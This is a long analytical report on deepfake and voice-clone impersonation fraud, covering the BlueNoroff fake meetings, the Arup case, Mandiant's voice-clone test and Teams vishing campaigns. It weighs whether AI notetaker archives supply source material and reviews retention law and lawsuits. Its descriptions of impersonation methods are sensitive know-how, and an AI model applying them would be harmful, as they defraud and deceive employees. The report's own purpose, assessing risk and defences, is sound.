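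The files led Arctic Wolf to 100 people whose likenesses the attackers held. The server had real video of 36 of them and still photographs of five. Another 48 were marked as archived, so the attackers had once hosted their files but no longer offered them at the same address. One person had a video in a different format, and the remaining ten are unexplained.

Some of the 100 people may never have joined a fake meeting. One folder held 130 profile photos taken from websites and social media, so a person could be in the collection only because they had a picture online. The 36 people with real video are the strongest evidence of reuse.

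Most of the 100 were senior people in a small industry. Eighty worked in cryptocurrency or finance, and 45 were chief executives or founders. This suited the attackers' method of choosing participants whom each target would expect to see on such a call. At least one of the 100 has posted on LinkedIn that the attackers used their identity to approach others.

The Russian security company Kaspersky had already described an earlier stage of the campaign, which it calls GhostCall and says began by mid-2023. According to Kaspersky's *Crypto wasted*, published in October 2025, each target saw video of three participants. When a clip ran out, the page switched to that person's profile picture, as if they had turned the camera off. Many victims later wrote that they had seen deepfakes, but Kaspersky found that the videos were real recordings secretly made of earlier victims.

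That finding casts some doubt on a case that comes closer to the impersonation of colleagues. The Digital Watch article *North Korea's BlueNoroff uses deepfakes in Zoom calls to hack crypto workers* reports that, according to the security company Huntress, an employee of a cryptocurrency foundation joined a group call with AI-generated replicas of company executives. The real executives were certainly not on the call, but it is less certain that AI generated the footage of them, since so many other targets mistook genuine footage for fakes.

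BlueNoroff does use some AI in its fake meetings. In July 2026 the security company JUMPSEC published an analysis of the software behind them, whose source code the operators had left exposed on their live servers. JUMPSEC reports that the attackers place faces made with ChatGPT over the body movements of people they filmed in earlier meetings. Arctic Wolf, working from data embedded in the video files, thinks the movements most likely came from the operators filming themselves. If Arctic Wolf is right, the composite videos use a real person's name and perhaps their looks, but no recording of them. Either way, the unedited clips are real footage of victims.

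### A silent meeting

The attackers barely use voices in this campaign. The fake call has no sound, which gives them an excuse to ask the target to install an "update". The operator types in the chat that a microphone keeps cutting out. Arctic Wolf found eight AI-generated images on the server, all made with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and no sign of any other AI generator. The Zoom version of the page and one of the Teams versions recorded video without audio. Another Teams version recorded sound, so the group has probably collected some voices it could clone.

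The recordings also came from the attackers' own pages, not from Zoom, Teams or a meeting assistant, so shorter retention by an assistant's vendor would not have removed any of them. Most of the people deceived were industry contacts who may have met once at a conference, not colleagues who speak every week.

The BlueNoroff case is relevant to meeting archives because of the labour involved. The group's operators sorted video by person, labelled many of the files with names and picked faces to match each target's acquaintances, working roughly office hours, Monday to Friday, Korean time. A fraudster without a salaried team would find much of that sorting already done in an AI meeting assistant's archive.

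BlueNoroff could probably have opened some meeting archives too. Its malware stole saved passwords and cookies from victims' browsers, and those can open a notetaker account as easily as any other. Arctic Wolf describes the group using what it stole to get at cryptocurrency and to approach new victims through Telegram. A hijacked account is better than a cloned voice for approaching someone, since it already contains years of real messages between its owner and the new victim, so an attacker who has one has little reason to listen to old meetings.

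### Mandiant's warning and its test

Mandiant's *Whose Voice Is It Anyway?* (Astranova and Issa, 2024) warns that an attacker who breaks into a computer might find voicemails, training materials or meeting recordings on it. The attacker could use them to clone a particular person's voice without speaking to that person, and then call others in the organisation.

Astranova and Issa forecast what attackers could do with stored meeting recordings, but they don't cite a case. They also describe a method that needs no stored recordings. An impostor posing as the help desk could call an administrator, record the conversation and clone the administrator's voice for the next call. If attackers can do this, deleting old meetings would protect people who never answer calls from strangers better than it protects everyone else.

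Mandiant tested a cloned voice in late 2023, when a client hired it to try to break into the client's network. The team chose to impersonate a member of the client's security staff, who gave explicit permission. It used public information about employees to pick people likely to recognise that person's voice, and called them from a number made to look genuine. After several calls went to voicemail, a security administrator who reported to the impersonated person answered with "Hey boss, what's up?"

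The caller blamed a fault in the company's VPN, the software that gives staff a private connection to its network. This was easy to believe because the VPN provider was having a global outage at the time. The administrator dismissed two security warnings and ran a file at the caller's request, which gave Mandiant access.

Although this is only one call, it is useful evidence about how well listeners detect cloned voices. The administrator worked in security and knew the voice well, and Mandiant describes the clone only as reaching "a passable level of realism". The call is consistent with the laboratory studies, in which familiarity with a speaker gave listeners no clear advantage.

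Mandiant's exercise was a single call, with no comparison call in an ordinary voice. The administrator may have recognised the number before hearing the voice, and the outage made the story more believable. The exercise also doesn't test the warning about stored meetings. Astranova and Issa don't say where the voice sample came from, and the team had no need to steal one because the person being copied had agreed to help.

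A similar test used public audio. In TechTarget's *Real-world AI voice cloning attack*, the ethical hacker Rob Shapland describes being hired to get into a senior employee's email. Shapland cloned the voice of one of the company's IT leaders from a 60-minute conference talk on YouTube and spoke to the employee live in that voice. The employee, who had worked there for 15 years, approved the login that let Shapland in. The source of the voice is known, but it isn't clear how well the employee knew the IT leader, so the test is weaker evidence than Mandiant's about familiar listeners. The attackers who copied the voice of Wiz's chief executive also used a conference talk.

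### Where the Arup footage came from

The best-known fraud involving fake colleagues targeted Arup, a British engineering firm, and early reports suggested that the criminals had worked from recorded meetings. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about confidential transactions. The employee joined a video conference in which everybody else was fake, then made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. The firm lost HK$200 million, or about US$26 million. Police didn't identify the company, but Fortune (2024) and other outlets named Arup that May.

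According to RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, police said at a briefing in February that the criminals had based the fake participants on "genuine online conferences held in the past". The Independent's *Fraudsters use deepfake technology to trick employee into paying millions* added that the company's staff had attended those conferences. On their own, these reports suggest that someone had got hold of recordings of Arup's internal meetings.

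In other reports of what police said, the material came from public sources. Baron Chan, the senior officer who spoke to the press, said that the scammers had found YouTube video and audio of the people they impersonated, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). Kong, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, also wrote of publicly available footage. The most considered account is the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024. It reported that police believed the criminals had downloaded public video clips of the impersonated officer, and the officer's voice, from the internet and used them to make the conference.

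The two versions are compatible if the "online conferences" were webinars or panel discussions that somebody had posted online. Chan spoke of downloaded videos in both. The June answer is more reliable because police had had almost five months to investigate, although the case was still open and the answer gave only what was "believed", not what had been proven. It also mentions only the finance chief. Chan's remark about YouTube covers everyone impersonated, but footage of the less senior people would have been harder to find there.

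Arup said that none of its internal systems had been compromised. Construction Management's *Arup victim of multimillion deepfake scam* prints that statement a few lines after repeating the claim about past video conferences, which shows that the first version was still being repeated after it had been corrected. Arup would have reason to play down a break-in, but its statement agrees with what police found.

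The criminals needed little material for the fake conference because they had recorded it in advance and it included no conversation with the employee. After giving instructions, they ended the call on some pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. Their request for confidentiality would also have discouraged the employee from asking colleagues about it. Details from internal meetings might have made the story richer, but the criminals got the money without them.

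Hong Kong police described a second case in the same answer. In May 2024, someone posing as the British finance chief of a trading company contacted an employee on WhatsApp and then held a video meeting of nearly 30 minutes, in which the employee was told to transfer almost HK$4 million. Police again believed the source material was public video.

### Calls from a department

Criminals can also pose as colleagues without imitating a specific person. In the help-desk campaigns of 2026, callers on Microsoft Teams told employees they were from the company's IT department and persuaded them to hand over control of their computers.

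Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked one such campaign from January to April. The callers approached more than 150 employees at at least ten companies, using outside Teams accounts with names such as "help desk" and sometimes the names of real people in the industry. Many calls went unanswered or lasted only seconds, while successful ones often took 10 to 15 minutes. Unit 42 says the method is appealing because a professional voice creates trust, but it doesn't describe a clone of any particular person's voice.

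The security company Sophos followed another campaign, against dozens of organisations, almost all in the United States and Canada. Demboski's *Chaos in Teams vishing* lists account names the callers used, including "EthanParker" and "DylanHarper". The names sound like those of employees, and the callers reused them on several of their domains. Most calls lasted about two minutes. At least three intrusions ended in ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays. In one of these, the attackers locked the files less than 17 hours after first gaining access.

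An impostor who invents a colleague has no real voice to match, so recordings of keynotes or meetings are no use for cloning. Staff in a large company rarely know everyone in IT, so a stranger's voice on a support call is normal. Teams displayed a warning to the employees that the contact came from outside the organisation, but it evidently didn't stop all of them.

These campaigns are weaker evidence about payment fraud because they depended on volume. One account described by Unit 42 approached five or six people within minutes, which leaves a caller no time to study a company's meetings. Someone trying to get one clerk to pay a large invoice has much more to gain from preparation. A request to change a supplier's bank account could plausibly come from the finance manager, but not from IT.

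### No confirmed clone from a stolen archive

By early December 2026, a web search and a news search had found no confirmed case of criminals cloning a colleague's voice from a stolen meeting archive. Two searches can't rule one out, since court records or reports in other languages may describe one. But the many companies that sell protection against cloned voices would have had reason to publicize a confirmed case, so a well-documented one would probably have been easy to find.

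The simplest explanation is that fraud using meeting material is rare because criminals have easier methods. They can copy executives from public talks, as Google Cloud reports they do, record other people themselves, or commit fraud without imitating a familiar voice. Getting into an archive is an extra step that can fail, as it did with tl;dv's private recordings. There has also been little time, since the intruders took Mercor's data only in March and whoever has the recordings may not have used them yet.

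The other explanation is that this fraud happens and nobody can tell. Nothing in a cloned voice shows which recording it was made from. Victims usually have no recording of the call, and they report the missing money. Even expert investigators may be unable to confirm the victim's account. Inman and Hernandez (2026), in *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering*, describe a fake Zoom call by a North Korean group that overlaps with BlueNoroff. The victim reported seeing what looked like a deepfake of another company's chief executive. Mandiant could not recover evidence that the attackers had used AI, so it could not determine what they might have made the video from.

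Investigators also find public sources more easily than private ones. If a finance chief has talks on YouTube, police can find them in minutes and reasonably conclude that the criminals used them, but they have no similar way to discover that the criminals used a stolen meeting instead. Some frauds attributed to public footage could therefore have had another source. In the BlueNoroff case, researchers could be sure only because they saw the attackers' servers, files and code.

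Hong Kong's privacy regulator (PCPD, 2024) lists video calls, along with social media and public footage, as sources of the faces and voices fraudsters have used to impersonate relatives, friends and colleagues. It doesn't link these sources to particular cases, and "video calls" could mean either stolen recordings or calls the fraudsters made to their victims.

The lack of public cases is stronger evidence if investigators often trace a voice to its source and publish what they find. If they do so in one fraud out of 20, and criminals have committed ten frauds with voices from stolen archives, the chance that none has become public is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 100 such frauds, the chance is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If investigators trace and publish only one in 100, the chance that 100 frauds have produced no public case is about 37%. Nobody has measured the real rate, but at any plausible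 rate the lack of public cases is fair evidence that there haven't been many hundreds of these frauds, though it does very little to rule out ten.

Frauds that copy people with no public recordings would be easier to interpret. If an accounts clerk gets a call from a convincing clone of a finance manager who speaks on budget calls but never in public, the voice must have come from a private source. Even then, that source could be a voicemail greeting or a phone call the impostor recorded, rather than a meeting archive. The known cases mostly involve chief executives, founders and finance chiefs, who have plenty of public footage. This makes public footage the more likely source, at least for clones good enough to draw attention.

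Stolen transcripts would leave even less of a trace. A clerk who pays a false invoice may remember that the caller knew about the late delivery, but the caller could also have learned that from an insider, a hacked mailbox or a talkative supplier. The absence of confirmed voice clones is therefore weak evidence about whether criminals have used meeting notes to prepare a story.

Criminal trials could supply some of the missing evidence, because prosecutors can examine seized computers. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reports that three people arrested in Europe are awaiting extradition to the United States over frauds that cost companies nearly $130 million. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the alleged scheme used both fake voices and fake video. If the case reaches court, the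 evidence may show where the voices came from. An assistant vendor's logs would also be a good source, because they could link the download of a recording to a fraudulent call weeks later, if the vendor still has the logs when the fraud is discovered.

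## How long meeting material is kept and what the law requires

A thief can copy a recording for as long as anyone keeps it, and a vendor can't trace a download to a fraudulent call once its logs are gone. Most assistants let the customer choose a retention period. By default, one small vendor deletes audio within minutes of the meeting, while two of the best-known notetakers have no fixed limit.

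### What the services keep by default

The dates in the table show when each policy or description was current.

| Service | Audio and video | Transcript | Voiceprint or voice profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Teams (May–June 2026) | 120 days, then up to 93 days in a recycle bin | Same as the recording | Opt-in; deleted after a year without use |
| Zoom (November 2026; voiceprint rule undated) | The account's own setting | The account's own setting, down to zero days | Opt-in; deleted within two years of the last interaction |
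| Otter (July 2026) | "As long as necessary" | Same | Same |
| Fireflies (September 2025) | Until "no longer needed" or a user asks for deletion | Same | No published schedule, according to plaintiffs |
| Granola (August 2026) | Saves none, by its own account | Text, which also trains models in anonymised form on some plans | No voiceprint claim in the suit against it |

Teams has the clearest default, with recordings expiring after 120 days. Administrators can change that to as little as one day or turn expiry off. Expired recordings go to the recycle bin, which work accounts normally empty after 93 days, so under both defaults someone could recover a recording for 213 days. A new setting affects only later recordings, so a company that cuts the period to 30 days in December will still have its November recordings until March. Anyone with edit permission on a recording can also postpone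 or remove its expiry date.

Microsoft introduced automatic expiry to save storage. According to *Best Practices for Teams Meeting Recordings Governance* on Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators, the company's reasoning was that only 5% of recordings were watched 60 days or more after the meeting, and only 1% after 120 days. Halving the default from 120 days to 60 would therefore have inconvenienced the viewers of about 4% of recordings.

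Zoom has no single retention period for meeting material. Zoom's *Data Governance and Privacy* ties AI content to the retention period of the service that produced it and lets customers set their own. Ray_Harwood (2022), a customer answering another on Zoom's forum in *Cloud Recording*, wrote that an individual's recordings stay until the user deletes them, as long as they fit the storage allowance. That answer is old, but it explains why employers' settings matter. Among American universities, UNC Charlotte keeps meeting summaries for 30 days, according to *What are the retention policies for AI Companion summaries and recordings?*, and Tufts University keeps them for 730 days, according to *Zoom AI Companion*. Washington State University's *Policies and Compliance* sets a default of 365 days for cloud recordings.

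Zoom account administrators can also set transcript retention to zero days. Zoom then writes the summary from temporary text and discards that text, so nobody can generate a new summary later. But a cloud recording can still create its own transcript, and participants may be running their own assistants. At Tufts, Zoom has automatically saved a transcript with every meeting summary since March 2025, so a host who wants only a summary also gets a transcript of the whole conversation.

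Google Meet saves recordings to the organiser's Google Drive, where they normally stay until someone deletes them or the employer's deletion rule removes them.

The independent notetakers are vaguer about how long they keep material. Otter's *Data retention policy*, which the company supplied to Slack, sets no fixed period. Otter stores personal information "as long as necessary" for the purposes listed in its privacy policy, or as long as the law requires. According to *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) by ZwillGen, a law firm that advises technology companies, plaintiffs argue that this means indefinitely, because one of those purposes is training Otter's AI, which has no real end date. If Granola's statement that it saves no audio is right, the material it keeps is the least useful for cloning a voice, although it is also the assistant that other participants are least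 likely to notice.

Some vendors delete recordings sooner than the text made from them. SuperOffice, which sells customer-management software with a meeting assistant, deletes recordings after 30 days by default but keeps transcripts and summaries for as long as the customer's account exists. Nyota deletes audio and video by default as soon as the transcript is ready, usually 5 to 15 minutes after the meeting, according to its *Privacy settings and data retention*. These policies remove the audio an impersonator could use to clone a voice, but keep text that could help them make up a believable story.

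### Deleted files and people without accounts

Files can often be recovered after their deletion date. Zoom keeps deleted cloud recordings in a trash folder for 30 days, according to a Zoom employee's 2023 reply to Mark_CSU in *Cloud recording auto deletion settings clarification(s)*. A thief with the right person's password may be able to restore files from a trash folder or recycle bin. Vendors usually also keep backups in case a system fails. Customers can rarely see when these backups expire or make them expire sooner, but backups are also harder for an outsider to reach with a stolen login.

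People who appear in someone else's recording have much less control. When participants belong to different Zoom accounts, Zoom may process their conversation under the other account's settings. If the supplier hosts the budget call, the finance manager's voice could stay in the supplier's archive for two years even if her own employer has a 30-day rule. Cruz was not a Fireflies user, and Werman and Frawley write that the company deletes information when it decides the information is no longer needed or when a user requests it.

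Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) warns that Otter keeps the data it has already captured after an administrator cuts off its access to the company's systems. Granola acknowledges in its policy that nobody can extract data from a model once training is complete. The data Otter keeps is the greater concern for impersonation.

The rules for voice profiles are tighter than those for recordings, although a voiceprint alone is of little use to an impostor. Microsoft deletes a Teams voice profile immediately if the user opts out, and within 90 days if the employer deletes the user's account. Administrators have also been able to delete profiles since spring 2026, according to Microsoft's *New enrollment dashboard and data deletion controls in Teams Admin Center*. Zoom's limit is two years, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks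 changes in companies' terms.

### Thirty days against three years

An employee who spends 8 hours a week in recorded meetings and speaks for 15% of that time adds 1.2 hours of speech to the archive each week. If the employer deletes recordings after 30 days, the archive always contains about 5 hours of that person's speech, compared with about 188 hours if the employer keeps them for three years.

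Either amount is far more than an instant clone can use, since five hours would fill 600 reference clips of 30 seconds. Deleting recordings after a set number of days, however few, would still leave enough audio to clone a regular speaker's voice.

A shorter retention period does help people who seldom speak. If someone talks for 20 seconds in one recorded meeting each quarter, a thief who copied a 30-day archive on a random day would have only about a one-in-three chance of getting a usable sample of that person's voice. A three-year archive would always contain about a dozen.

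A shorter retention period also reduces the number of former employees whose voices are in the archive. In a company of 1,000 where 150 people leave each year, a three-year archive contains the voices of about 450 former employees and a 30-day archive those of about 12. A clone of a former employee is less useful inside the company, where staff probably know that the person has left. Suppliers and customers may not know, and the former employee is unlikely to notice that someone is using their name.

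Keeping transcripts for less time reduces their volume in proportion. At ordinary speaking speed, this employee's meetings produce about 310,000 words in 30 days and 11 million in three years. The risk of a convincing pretext falls by less, because the latest month contains the unpaid invoices and current deadlines that an impostor would most want. A 30-day limit mostly removes older material, such as last year's price negotiation, a complaint about a manager, or the account manager's explanation of how the supplier's approvals work. Some of that would still be useful in a fraud.

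The calculation assumes that a thief copies the archive once. A thief with access for six months could also collect each new meeting before it expires, and would get about 212 days of meetings under the 30-day rule and 1,277 days under the three-year rule. The longer rule would then expose about six times as much material, rather than 36 times. The tl;dv flaw may have lasted six months, although it exposed only meeting details.

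### Illinois: written consent and a deletion schedule

Most American suits over voiceprints are brought under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), because it lets individuals sue private companies. Werman and Frawley quote its main requirements in their *Class Action Complaint* against Fireflies. Before collecting a voiceprint, a company must tell the person in writing, state the purpose and how long it will collect, store and use the voiceprint, and obtain a written release. It must also publish a retention schedule and rules for permanently destroying the data. The company must destroy the data when the original purpose is satisfied or three years after the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.

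The effect of that deadline depends on why the vendor made the voiceprint. If the vendor wanted only to separate the speakers in one transcript, that purpose arguably ends when the transcript is finished. If it wanted to recognise the same people in later meetings, as the plaintiffs allege Otter does, the purpose continues. The three-year limit then gives a regular participant little protection, because each new meeting could count as another interaction and restart the three years.

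Vendors have a financial reason to care about the law because a plaintiff can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A class of 5,000 people with one negligent violation each could claim $5 million before legal fees.

A company could comply fully with the law and still keep most of the material useful to an impostor. The law covers voiceprints but, at least as companies have traditionally read it, not ordinary recordings, so a vendor could delete every voiceprint on schedule and keep the audio for ten years. It also requires companies to protect biometric data with reasonable care, which helps somewhat against theft, but it doesn't limit how many recordings a customer can download or what a recipient can do with a cloned voice.

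### Europe: no longer than necessary

European data protection law covers more of the archive. The GDPR applies to any information about an identifiable person, including the finance manager's recorded voice, her words in the transcript and her name on the guest list. Under its storage limitation principle, organisations may not keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. Thomas and Pregasen add that controllers need a lawful basis, have to notify people, and should collect no more than they need.

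The GDPR doesn't set a fixed retention period. A company that records a meeting only to produce minutes would struggle to justify keeping the audio for three years. One that records sales calls to settle disputes about what its staff promised has a better argument for keeping them for a year or two. Otter's phrase "as long as necessary" closely resembles the legal standard, but participants can't tell from it when the recording will be deleted. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people the storage period or, where that isn't possible, the criteria they use to decide it.

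People without accounts also have more options than Cruz had in Illinois. They can ask the organisation that recorded them for a copy of their data and, in many circumstances, ask it to delete the data. But they have to know about the recording first, and they may have to write to each supplier separately. An organisation can also refuse to delete data it needs for a legal claim.

Storage limitation is the most relevant of these rules to impersonation because it applies to sound and text whether or not anybody computes a voiceprint. But a 30-day retention period would satisfy most regulators and, as in the worked example, still leave five hours of the employee's speech in storage.

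### The Otter ruling

The first substantial American decision about an AI notetaker came in August 2026 in *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*, which combines four suits filed in August and September 2025. One of them, listed in Law360's *Pierson Walker et al v. Otter.ai, Inc* (2025), accused the company of collecting voiceprints without a published policy on keeping and destroying them.

Eumi K. Lee, a federal judge in San Jose, California, refused to dismiss the main claims against Otter.ai. According to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026), Lee found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged an injury from having their private conversations recorded, transcribed and kept without their consent. Lee allowed claims under the federal wiretap law, the California Invasion of Privacy Act and BIPA to proceed.

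Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026) adds that several plaintiffs had not shown that they could reasonably expect privacy in their meetings.

Otter had argued that it only provides a service to whoever switches it on. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that this argument failed at the dismissal stage because the plaintiffs plausibly alleged that Otter kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes, including developing machine-learning models. On those allegations, Otter could count as a third-party eavesdropper under California law. A judge takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true at this stage, so Lee did not find that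 Otter had done any of this.

That reasoning gives vendors a stronger incentive to stop reusing conversations than to delete them sooner. A vendor that stored recordings for five years purely on its customers' instructions might have a better defence than one that trained on them and deleted them after 30 days, even though the five-year archive would be more useful to an impostor.

Wiretap law has little bearing on how long a vendor keeps a recording that everyone agreed to. If the vendor captured the conversation without the consent the law requires, deleting the recording the next morning doesn't undo the violation. A company could respond to the Otter ruling by improving its notices without shrinking its archive.

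### Fireflies, Granola, Zoom and Google

Cruz sued Fireflies only under BIPA, and the proposed class excludes anyone who agreed to the company's terms before it collected their voice data, so the case is a fairly direct test of what duties a vendor has to non-users. Barnes & Thornburg lists a separate action, *Parrinello v. Fireflies.AI Corp.*, in California.

*Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed on July 30, 2026, is more about notice than storage. Granola captures audio from the user's computer, and its optional notices to other participants are off unless the customer enables them. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) notes that customers on certain plans can opt out of model training but participants without accounts cannot.

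The federal wiretap claim against Granola looks weak. Federal law generally allows recording if one participant consents, and the Granola user did. The plaintiffs rely on an exception for recordings made to commit a crime or a civil wrong, but according to Barnes & Thornburg, the federal appeals court for the region requires a wrongful purpose beyond the recording itself. If the federal claim fails, the plaintiffs would be left with claims under California law, and their lead plaintiff is in Florida. When the firm reviewed the Otter, Fireflies and Granola cases on August 12, no court had ruled on the merits of any of them.

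*Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent* (Richards, 2026) reports that Ken Sheldon and Shanaya Grant sued Zoom on September 25, 2026, accusing it of making voiceprints to tell speakers apart and of having no policy on when it deletes them. Zoom's two-year rule appears to answer the second accusation, but it covers features that users opt into. The plaintiffs allege that AI Companion makes voiceprints of people who never opted in, including guests who saw only the message "AI Companion has been turned on".

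They also tested a Zoom developer tool called Scribe, which they claim runs on the same technology. They gave it audio from a meeting and short, unlabelled voice samples that they had recorded separately, and they say it matched every sample to the right person. If so, Scribe can match a voice to a supplied sample, but that doesn't show that AI Companion stores a voiceprint after an ordinary meeting, where Zoom already knows which connection each voice came from.

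In July 2026, a court dismissed the complaint in *Thele v. Google*, which concerns the Gemini assistant in Gmail, Chat and Meet. It found that the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini accessed or shown concrete harm. It also refused to let them seek an order against the features, because they could turn the features off themselves. That reason would not apply to someone in Cruz's position, who has no setting to turn off. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

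Rulings on AI that listens to telephone calls are also mixed. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that a California federal court refused in November 2025 to dismiss a privacy claim against Invoca, which analyses calls to businesses, but that defendants have won other early rulings.

### When a recording counts as a voiceprint

How far BIPA covers meeting archives depends heavily on the distinction between a recording and a voiceprint. *Delgado v. Meta Platforms* is the most important recent case on that question, though it concerns Facebook and Messenger rather than meetings. Natalie Delgado, an Illinois user, alleged that Meta took her voiceprint when she used the apps' audio functions. Meta replied that it held only recordings and had never used them to identify her.

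*Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* (Varona, 2026) reported on June 25 that Judge Susan Illston declined to end the case in Meta's favour. According to Barnes & Thornburg, Illston wrote that Meta's actual use of the data was not the main question, because "BIPA applies if it could" identify Delgado. Delgado had evidence that Meta could link recordings to people through their accounts and through systems that estimate likely matches. Illston also rejected the argument that a voiceprint exists only if someone has formally enrolled a voice, but declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

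This could bring far more of a meeting assistant's archive under the Illinois rules. A vendor that sells speaker recognition and stores a separate audio file for each participant, labelled with a name and email address, might need written consent and a published deletion schedule for the recordings themselves. An impostor needs those files for a reference clip. Sheldon and Grant seem to have tested Scribe to show this kind of capability.

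But Illston's decision sends a disputed question to trial and doesn't bind other judges. A vendor could also respond by dropping speaker recognition and keeping the audio, which would reduce its legal risk under BIPA but leave people's voices just as easy to clone.

In September 2026, Meta won a different voiceprint case, which a California Messenger user had brought under an anti-hacking law (MediaPost, *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'*, 2026). Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that the judge found the user had agreed to the use of his data when he signed up for an account. A separate BIPA case continues (Kimery, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*, 2026). Meta's defence would be hard to use against people who never signed up, and their speech makes up much of a notetaker's archive.

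### When the law forbids deletion

Privacy law generally pushes companies to delete meeting material, while litigation and record-keeping rules can require them to keep it. Thomas and Pregasen advise companies to include recordings, transcripts, summaries and AI analyses in their litigation hold procedures, with a clear way to suspend routine deletion. They also warn that each of these can become evidence in a lawsuit and contradict the others. Public bodies have further duties. At Washington State University, staff cannot delete a recording that is subject to a litigation hold or a public records request, even if its retention period has expired, and the university's records schedule may require longer storage depending on the subject.

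Legal holds tend to cover the meetings that an impostor would find most useful. If the supplier from the budget call sues over the late invoice, the company has to preserve that call, and probably other meetings about the same payments, until the dispute ends. Those recordings contain the finance manager's voice, the sums involved and the supplier's side of the argument. Lawsuits against vendors also prolong retention. Cruz wants Fireflies to delete her data, but while her case is pending, Fireflies generally has to preserve whatever is relevant to it, which may include the recording she objects to.

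How much extra material a legal hold makes a company keep depends on how precisely the company can apply it. A company that can mark individual meetings keeps a few extra files. One that can only switch off automatic deletion for everybody would, after a two-year lawsuit, have about 130 hours of the example employee's speech instead of five, plus two years of transcripts from teams unconnected to the dispute. Copying the relevant meetings to a store that only the legal team can open, and letting the rest expire, satisfies the same duty and leaves far less material for a thief to find.

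## What vendors could limit and what each limit would achieve

The law gives vendors some reason to keep less meeting material but leaves most design decisions to them and their customers. The limits vendors could adopt differ mainly in whether they deny an impersonator voice samples, details for a believable story, or neither.

### Storing less

A vendor can delete the audio as soon as it has a transcript. Granola sends sound from the user's microphone and computer to a transcription company during the meeting and saves no recording, so nobody can play the meeting back. According to Granola's *Security, Privacy & Data FAQs*, outside services delete their copies too. OpenAI also deletes the audio from ChatGPT's record mode, which takes notes on meetings, immediately after transcription, according to its *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode*. Transcripts and summaries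 follow the retention policy set by the customer's administrator.

Keeping no audio protects against voice cloning better than any retention period measured in days, because a thief who copies the archive gets no reference clip of anyone. It also protects guests such as Cruz. However, outsiders have to trust the vendor's claim that it keeps no audio, and another participant may be recording the same call with a different tool.

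Granola keeps notes and transcripts indefinitely unless the user or an administrator sets a limit. Only its Enterprise plan offers automatic deletion of transcripts.

A vendor can also avoid holding the material by transcribing on the user's own computer. The maker of Oaken Notes, a Mac notetaker, says the app does all its processing on the Mac and needs no account or internet connection. With no central store, a flaw like the missing isolation at tl;dv could not expose thousands of customers at once. Malware can still steal files from a laptop, so the maker's claim that this design makes leaks impossible goes too far.

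Granola, for example, keeps a copy of users' notes on their computers, and some users had built their own tools that read it. Granola (2026) announced in April that it was finishing the encryption of these files. If a customer's script could read them, malware running on the same account probably could too. Keeping everything on laptops also means that employers lose the single place where they could enforce a retention period, apply a litigation hold or see who opened a file.

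Users would lose little if vendors stopped using voiceprints. Granola labels speakers with their display names from Google Meet, Zoom or Teams. When those are unavailable, it labels the user's microphone "Me" and everyone else "Them", and its AI tries to infer names from the conversation. The labels are somewhat less accurate, mostly when several people share a microphone. But giving up voiceprints would barely hinder an impostor as long as the vendor keeps the recordings.

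### Narrowing access

Anyone who signs in with a stolen password sees what the account's owner sees. Granola has no passwords or two-factor authentication of its own and relies on Google, Microsoft or the employer's sign-in system, so an account is about as safe as the email account behind it.

For links and automatic emails, the safest default is the smallest audience that still makes the notes useful. Google Meet's default is to share notes only with invited guests inside the organisation (*New admin controls for "Take notes for me" sharing settings*, 2026). In the budget call, this would send the notes to the three employees but not to the supplier. Administrators can narrow the default to the host and co-hosts or widen it to everyone invited, and they can stop hosts from changing it. With a narrow default, anyone who wants to send the notes outside the organisation has to take an extra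 step.

Granola describes its notes as private by default, but a shared note's link has opened for anyone who has it unless the user changed a setting. TechYes' *Granola note links ai training psa* reports the company's defence that the links work like Dropbox links, are invisible to search engines and exist only once a user decides to share. That is reasonable until somebody forwards the link or pastes it into the wrong chat. tl;dv's public meetings also relied on outsiders not finding the links, until an open database listed the meeting IDs.

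Stricter defaults for shared links don't always cover existing notes. Granola says that on its Free and Business plans, a stricter default applies only to notes created after the change, so a small company that tightens its settings would still have to check its old notes one by one. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator's restriction also covers existing notes, and individual users can't loosen it.

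A limit on bulk downloads would slow a thief who wants to copy every recording. Someone who attends ten recorded meetings a week builds up about 1,500 in three years. If the service allowed 20 downloads a day, copying them would take 75 days instead of an afternoon, giving the company much longer to notice. But an instant voice clone needs only one meeting, and a thief who can search the recordings can find one on a useful topic, such as a late invoice, in seconds. The limit would therefore help protect the many people whose voices a thief might collect, but would do little for someone the thief has already chosen.

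Customers also have good reasons to export in bulk, such as moving to another product or responding to a court. Granola lets users export their past notes as a spreadsheet file, and under the GDPR anyone can email Granola to request a machine-readable copy of their personal data. OpenAI gives business and education customers an interface for collecting record-mode transcripts for compliance. A vendor could keep these options but require administrator approval, a one-day delay and an alert to the account holder before a large export.

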